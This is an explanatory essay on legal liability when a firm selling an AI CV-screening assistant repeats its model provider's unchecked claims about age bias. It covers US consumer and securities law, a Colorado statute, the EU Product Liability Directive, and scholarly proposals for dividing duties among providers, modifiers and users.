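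Pell's check could not have caught this error, because it compared Fellside's count with records that contained the same mistake. Hollin therefore changes the label on the new figure to "stated by the provider, unchecked" until someone independent has examined it.

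## Who is liable when a repeated claim is wrong, and who should be

Fellside's miscount changed one figure by less than two percentage points, and Hollin corrected it before anyone complained. A false claim can do far more damage. Suppose that Fellside, instead of refusing to share its results on unequal treatment, tells Hollin in December 2026 that age makes no difference to Tarn 4.1. Its evidence is that average scores were within one point of each other in 1,000 pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's age. Hollin passes this on to employers. In the autumn of 2027 Hollin learns that Fellside tested only ages between 25 and 45, and that the assistant takes an average of six points off applicants over 55. By then the employer in Munich and Denver has rejected hundreds of applicants over 55.

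Hollin believed the claim and had it in writing. How much that helps depends on which law applies.

### US consumer law: evidence before the claim

Federal law bans deceptive acts and practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller knew the claim was false, so Hollin's good faith isn't a defence by itself. The FTC has also used the ban to protect small businesses, not only buyers of household goods.

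A seller can break this law even if its claim is true. Under the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making it. A claim about safety features needs competent and reliable scientific evidence. A firm that receives the notice and then breaks the rule can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

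How much evidence a firm needs depends partly on the harm a false claim would do and the cost of better evidence. People can lose jobs because of a false claim about age bias, and Hollin could have tested for that bias cheaply with matched CVs, so it would struggle to show that a letter from its supplier was enough.

The wording also matters, because the FTC's guidance tells businesses that an ad that specifies a level of support, with words such as "tests show", needs at least that level.

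| What Hollin writes | What an employer will understand | What Hollin needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Our scores don't depend on age" | The assistant treats all ages alike | A test of the assistant on the full range of ages |
| "Tests show no age bias" | Somebody tested the assistant and found none | Those tests |
| "Built on an age-neutral model" | The model is neutral, so the product is too | Evidence for both |
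| "Fellside reports a gap of under one point in its tests of Tarn 4.1. We haven't tested the assistant for age." | Fellside makes this claim and Hollin hasn't checked it | Fellside's letter, and no reason to doubt it |

Even the last version isn't completely safe in an advertisement. Advertisers need evidence for claims they make through other people, such as customers who endorse a product. If Hollin printed Fellside's figure in large type on its home page and the second sentence in a footnote, the FTC could treat the figure as Hollin's own claim. Hollin should therefore keep unchecked figures in the disclosure and out of its marketing.

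Leaving something out can also deceive. The FTC gives the example of a company that advertises a collection of books without saying that they are abridged. Reporting a test that stops at age 45 without mentioning the cutoff creates a similar problem.

In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado over an AI product with much the same weakness. Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing and was right just 53% of the time on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

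Fellside is responsible for its own claims to customers. Others can be liable if they help to prepare or spread a deceptive claim, or know about it. The FTC doesn't let an advertising agency rely only on its client's assurance that evidence exists. FindLaw, a legal information site, advises catalogues and online marketplaces to request the data behind a manufacturer's claims before presenting the product. If Garth Cloud lists Hollin's assistant in its marketplace, it should ask Hollin about the age claim. Hollin has even less excuse for not asking Fellside, because the assistant is Hollin's own product.

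### Section 11: when a firm may trust an expert

US securities law has a more developed standard for relying on other people's statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in the document a company files before it sells securities to the public. The company has almost no defence. Its directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the securities) can escape liability if they took enough care, and the care required depends on who made the statement.

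To avoid liability for an ordinary statement, a director or underwriter must show that, after a reasonable investigation, they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it. For a statement made on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, they don't have to investigate. They must show only that they did not believe the statement was untrue and had no reasonable ground to believe so. The test of reasonableness is what a prudent person would do when managing their own property. The expert must consent in writing to being named and is liable for the statements made on its authority.

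Courts have kept the easier standard narrow. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held that only the figures the auditors had certified counted as an expert's, although lawyers and accountants had helped to prepare much of the document. The underwriters lost because, although they had asked management sensible questions, they had not checked the answers against company records they could have asked to see.

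An expert's statement also stops being a defence when there are warning signs, which lawyers call red flags. The telecoms company WorldCom hid billions of dollars of costs in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved. The banks that underwrote its securities argued that they were entitled to trust the audit. In 2004 Judge Denise Cote refused to decide that question in their favour without a trial. WorldCom had reported spending 43% of its revenue on other companies' lines, compared with 46.8% for AT&T and 53.2% for Sprint. A jury could find that this gap should have made a careful bank investigate. The remaining banks settled before a jury could decide.

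Section 11 doesn't apply to Hollin's disclosure, but its distinctions are useful. Fellside's letter resembles management's answers in *BarChris*, since Fellside is describing its own product and earns money from selling it. Hollin should check such a statement as far as it reasonably can. Pell's work is closer to an audit, but it covers only the count for German documents. Hollin could borrow the consent rule by asking Pell to confirm in writing that the disclosure describes Pell's work correctly. This would take very little effort and would catch a supplier that exaggerated what its auditor had done.

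For claims about the assistant, Hollin is like the company that issues the securities, not its bank, so the defence could only help with what Hollin repeats about Tarn.

Several things should make a product builder stop and check a provider's claim:

- The result is much better than those for comparable models, and the provider doesn't explain why.
- The provider won't state how many trials it ran or which cases they covered.
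- The same figure reappears for a new version of the model.
- The outside firm that supposedly confirmed the claim won't describe what it examined.

None of these proves that the claim is false, but each removes the excuse for repeating it unchecked. Fellside's letter gave no age range, and Hollin should have noticed. The check would have been small. Suppose the gap between two matched CVs varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 5 points. With only 25 pairs of younger and older applicants, the margin of error is

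1.96 × 5/√25 ≈ 2 points

A penalty of six points would have been obvious.

### Colorado: dividing the fault

Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules in Senate Bill 26-189, so a rejected applicant in Denver can't sue Hollin for breaking them. But she can sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and the Act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable when a covered system materially influenced the decision. The court must divide liability between them according to their relative fault. The Act doesn't define that term, so judges will have to decide how much a false assurance should count.

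Suppose the applicant wins $100,000. The court assigns 60% of the fault to Hollin, which sold a product that penalised older people and repeated the age claim without asking which ages Fellside had tested. It assigns 40% to the employer, whose recruiters rejected low scorers without reading their CVs. Hollin's share is $60,000. Existing law, not the Act, determines whether the applicant can collect the whole sum from either firm.

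If Hollin had written "we haven't tested for age" and the employer had still rejected older applicants because of their scores, the employer would probably have borne a larger share of the liability. Hollin would still have sold a biased product, so it shouldn't expect disclosing the gap to remove its own share entirely. Compliance with the Act isn't a defence to a discrimination claim either.

A developer is liable under these rules only if the employer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. If the employer used Hollin's CV scores to choose whom to lay off, Hollin would have a good defence, provided it had not promoted that use.

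Courts were already considering claims against vendors under older laws. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against a supplier of screening software on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

#### Promises to pay each other's losses

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Large customers often demand one from small suppliers. The Act makes an indemnity void if it would protect a developer or deployer from paying damages for its own part in unlawful discrimination. An indemnity therefore can't shift the employer's 40% share of the damages to Hollin, or Hollin's 60% share to the employer.

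The ban has one exception. A developer that met its documentation duties can still enforce an indemnity if the employer used the product in a way the developer never intended or agreed to. Complete disclosure can therefore save Hollin money if a customer misuses the assistant. Both firms can also buy insurance, and the ban doesn't affect indemnities for other problems, such as data breaches.

The ban may work against Hollin when it negotiates with its own suppliers. It covers any contract for using such technology to make consequential decisions, including contracts between developers and deployers. A promise by Fellside to pay Hollin's share of a discrimination award might therefore be void. A promise by Fellside that its written answers are accurate may be safer, because Hollin would be claiming for Fellside's mistake and not its own. Hollin's contract is with Garth Cloud, though, and limits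 liability to 12 months' fees.

It is unclear whether the court could assign some of the fault to Fellside. Fellside knows from Hollin's letter of 7 December how Hollin uses Tarn, but the fault rules refer to "the developer's covered ADMT", meaning a complete decision-making system, and Tarn is a component of one. The Act does not change the ordinary rules for adding parties to a lawsuit, so Hollin or the employer could try to bring Fellside in and have a court settle the question.

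### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for the harm its defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The directive expressly covers software, including software that customers use over the internet. Member states must write the rules into national law, so details will vary.

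The rejected applicant in Munich will probably get no compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss aren't covered by themselves. An applicant who became clinically depressed might have a claim but would have to connect the illness to the product. Most applicants would instead sue the employer under German equal-treatment law.

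The directive matters much more for a product that can injure people. Suppose another company builds a sepsis tool on Tarn and sells it to a hospital in Munich. Fellside claims that Tarn reads numbers in scanned notes reliably, and the toolmaker repeats the claim in its brochure. The tool then reads a patient's lactate level of 4.0, a danger sign, as 0.4. Treatment starts late, and the patient suffers harm valued at €300,000.

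#### The component maker

The toolmaker is liable for the whole product, including the model inside it. It can't defend itself by showing that it trusted Fellside, and no contract or disclaimer can remove its liability to the patient. Fellside is liable too if Tarn was defective and made the tool defective. The patient can then collect the full €300,000 from either firm, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law.

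Fellside has a defence if the fault lay in the tool's design or in the toolmaker's instructions. It will also argue that a general-purpose model isn't defective just because it sometimes misreads a number. Courts haven't yet decided how reliable such a model has to be. If the toolmaker had used a free open-source model that its developer supplied outside any commercial activity, the directive wouldn't apply to that developer, and the toolmaker would bear the loss alone.

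The false claim matters to the case because a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product. A brochure that promises reliable readings raises that expectation. A warning does less to lower it, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

#### Evidence and presumptions

Normally the patient has to prove the defect, the harm and the connection between them. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

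The toolmaker can't hand over tests it never received, so the patient should sue Fellside as well. The court could then order Fellside to produce its records on scanned numbers. The court will presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

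The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could supply such a requirement once they apply. If the case is still too technically difficult for the patient to prove after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules weaken a toolmaker's incentive to avoid asking Fellside for its results. A toolmaker that never asks has nothing to disclose, but it also has little evidence to rebut a presumption against its own product.

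### Should the model provider carry the duty?

Under all these laws, a product builder can be liable for a claim that it could only partly check. The strongest reason for moving the duty to the model's provider is that the provider can do things nobody else can. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes allocating duties according to who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who profits and who can act. On that basis, the provider should test the model and report its limitations, while firms downstream stay responsible for the setting in which they use it. For instance, if a model sometimes reveals personal data from its training, the provider can find out why and retrain it, but a firm that rents the model can at best filter the output.

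Security is a serious objection to making providers publish more, but a provider can largely address it by publishing attack success rates and test conditions without the attacks themselves.

Publishing even a success rate gives attackers some help, since Fellside's figures show that attacks in German succeed more often than those in English. But attackers could soon find this out themselves. At the German success rate of 5.4%, an attacker needs about 19 attempts on average for one success (1/0.054), compared with about 65 in English (1/0.0155). Keeping the figures secret would do very little to protect employers from attackers and would deprive them of a useful warning.

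The provider may not have the evidence. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that for fairness it often doesn't. Researchers still know little about how training choices affect the way a finished product treats people, and changes that look fair in one setting can do damage in another. For example, a model that refuses to produce racist language may be useless for finding old property deeds that barred people from buying homes because of their race. Raman, Shen and colleagues therefore propose mostly indirect duties for providers, such as research into how their decisions affect products built on their models.

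Each argument is right about a different claim. Only Fellside can examine Tarn without its safeguards, so Fellside should be liable for what it reports about how Tarn behaves without them. Age bias in CV scores depends heavily on Hollin's prompt and scoring rules, and Hollin can measure it in a day, so Hollin should have the duty to test for it. Fellside should still be liable for its letter, because a firm that volunteers a figure can reasonably be expected to state which ages the figure covers.

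Teichmann's plan depends on a proposed AI Liability Directive that the European Commission had already withdrawn in 2025. Under that proposal, a breach of the AI Act would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. The Product Liability Directive similarly makes it easier to prove claims for injuries, but it does not cover the rejected applicant.

### Should firms that modify a model have duties of their own?

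A provider's test results can stop being accurate when someone else changes the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost, so many firms can afford it. If only the provider has duties, nobody has to check the altered model.

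The objection is cost, which falls hardest on small firms. A requirement that costs €50,000 a year would take 1.25% of a €4 million turnover, but 0.0005% of a €10 billion one. Microsoft's hosted OpenAI service alone grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023, and a regulator could hardly supervise them all. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce.

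Their answer is to start with voluntary guidance and rules for providers, and to add duties for modifiers only if harm makes them necessary. Even then, a firm would have duties only if it passed through these steps:

1. The original model is already subject to regulation.
2. The firm knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or has another reason to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk. A warning from the provider could be such a reason, as could a large amount of computing power.
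3. The firm then registers with an authority and shows either that its changes did not raise the risk too far or that it has reduced the risk again.

They suggest setting the computing threshold very high at first, perhaps at 10% of the level that brings a model under regulation. If that level were 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. A builder that fine-tuned with 10²⁰ operations would have used one ten-thousandth of that. Hollin, which has only written a prompt, would have no new duties.

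This reply deals well with cost but less well with accidents. A firm that weakens a safeguard by accident has not changed it knowingly, and if it never tests the result, it may have no other reason to suspect a problem. Requiring anyone who fine-tunes a model for sale to run the same short set of safety tests before and after would close most of that gap. The proposal also concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would not have caught Hollin's age problem, which came from using an unmodified model in a new setting.

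### Should firms disclose who supplies whom?

When an AI product discriminates, the cause may be the model, the product builder's changes or the customer's misuse. Raman and colleagues argue that providers should disclose whom they supply, because otherwise each firm can blame another and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Their definition of a provider includes anyone who makes a general-purpose model available, so both Garth Cloud and Fellside would have this duty.

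Disclosure would also reveal a harm that no single employer can see. Suppose someone applies for five jobs, and each employer's tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the tools make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject her is

0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

If all five run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%. Each employer sees one ordinary rejection, so only someone who knows which products share a model would think to look for the pattern.

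Companies will object that their customer lists are trade secrets. A rival could use Fellside's list to approach its best customers, and Hollin may not want competitors to know which model it uses. Raman and colleagues reply that a regulator or certification body could hold the information, or that firms could share it by consent. A confidential register would be enough to trace a fault, though researchers looking for patterns would also need some access. Product builders could also publish the name of the model they use. This reveals much less than a provider's whole customer list, and Hollin already does it.

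Once somebody found an error, a register would show who needed to hear about it. It can't show whether a claim is true, so it would not have revealed that Fellside's test stopped at age 45. Teichmann wants providers to warn downstream firms about newly discovered risks, much as manufacturers recall products. To do that, a provider needs a list of those firms, which Fellside may not have because it sells through hosts.

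### Starting from the person harmed

The applicant who lost a job has little interest in how firms divide their paperwork. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, begin with what can be done for someone after a failure. Their four remedies would look like this for an older applicant whom Hollin's assistant marked down:

| Remedy | What it would mean here | Who could provide it |
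|---|---|---|
| Recourse: stop the harm | Switch off the scores | Employer or Hollin |
| Repair: put things right | Have a recruiter read the CV and reconsider | Employer |
| Reparation: compensate | Pay for the lost opportunity | Employer, Hollin and perhaps Fellside |
| Prevention: stop a repeat | Test for age before every update | Hollin, with information from Fellside |

This approach exposes failures that a list of duties can miss. For example, Senate Bill 26-189 gives a rejected applicant a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the employer has already filled the job, the review may come too late to repair the harm, leaving compensation as the only remedy.

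A remedy depends on what is technically and legally possible, and on whether the firms agree to it or someone can compel them. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital case. A supplier updates its speech-to-text software, which becomes worse at transcribing certain medical terms spoken by doctors with some accents. Errors enter the patient records, and another company's sepsis model starts to miss cases. Hospitals stop using the sepsis model, and its maker may never learn what went wrong.

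Market structure changes the outcome. If one company owns the whole chain, it can find and fix the fault but has little reason to admit it. If many small firms compete, a hospital can easily switch sepsis models, but the replacement may rely on the same faulty transcripts. The case is hypothetical, so it shows how remedies could fail but not how often they do.

The main objection is that a right to a remedy is worth little if nobody is responsible for providing it. Hopkins and colleagues themselves warn of a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm plausibly blames another. Providers add to the problem by disclaiming responsibility in contract terms that customers can't negotiate. Dividing duties more precisely could make it worse, because firms could dispute each new boundary while the applicant waits for a remedy.

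One approach is to make a single firm pay the victim first and let it recover the money from others later. The Product Liability Directive does this for physical injuries by letting the victim claim full compensation from one manufacturer. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the regulated user of an AI system primarily responsible but would also hold suppliers responsible for what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. They warn that making the user solely liable would leave it responsible for risks it can't see or control.

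Pressure on the user can still lead suppliers to change their terms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires the firms it regulates to make sure outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could affect their service, and give the firms, their auditors and the regulator access to data. According to Reed and colleagues, this led suppliers to offer special terms for financial customers. A large employer or a whole regulated industry could probably get similar terms from a model provider, but Hollin couldn't get them alone.

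The firm that answers first also has to be able to pay. If 300 applicants each won $100,000 and Hollin bore 60% of the fault, it would owe

300 × $60,000 = $18 million

That is more than four years' turnover, so most of the applicants would go unpaid. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers might charge a small builder more than it could afford. Making Fellside jointly liable for harm its own false statement helped cause would protect the applicants better. It would also give Fellside a reason to check the age range before sending the letter.
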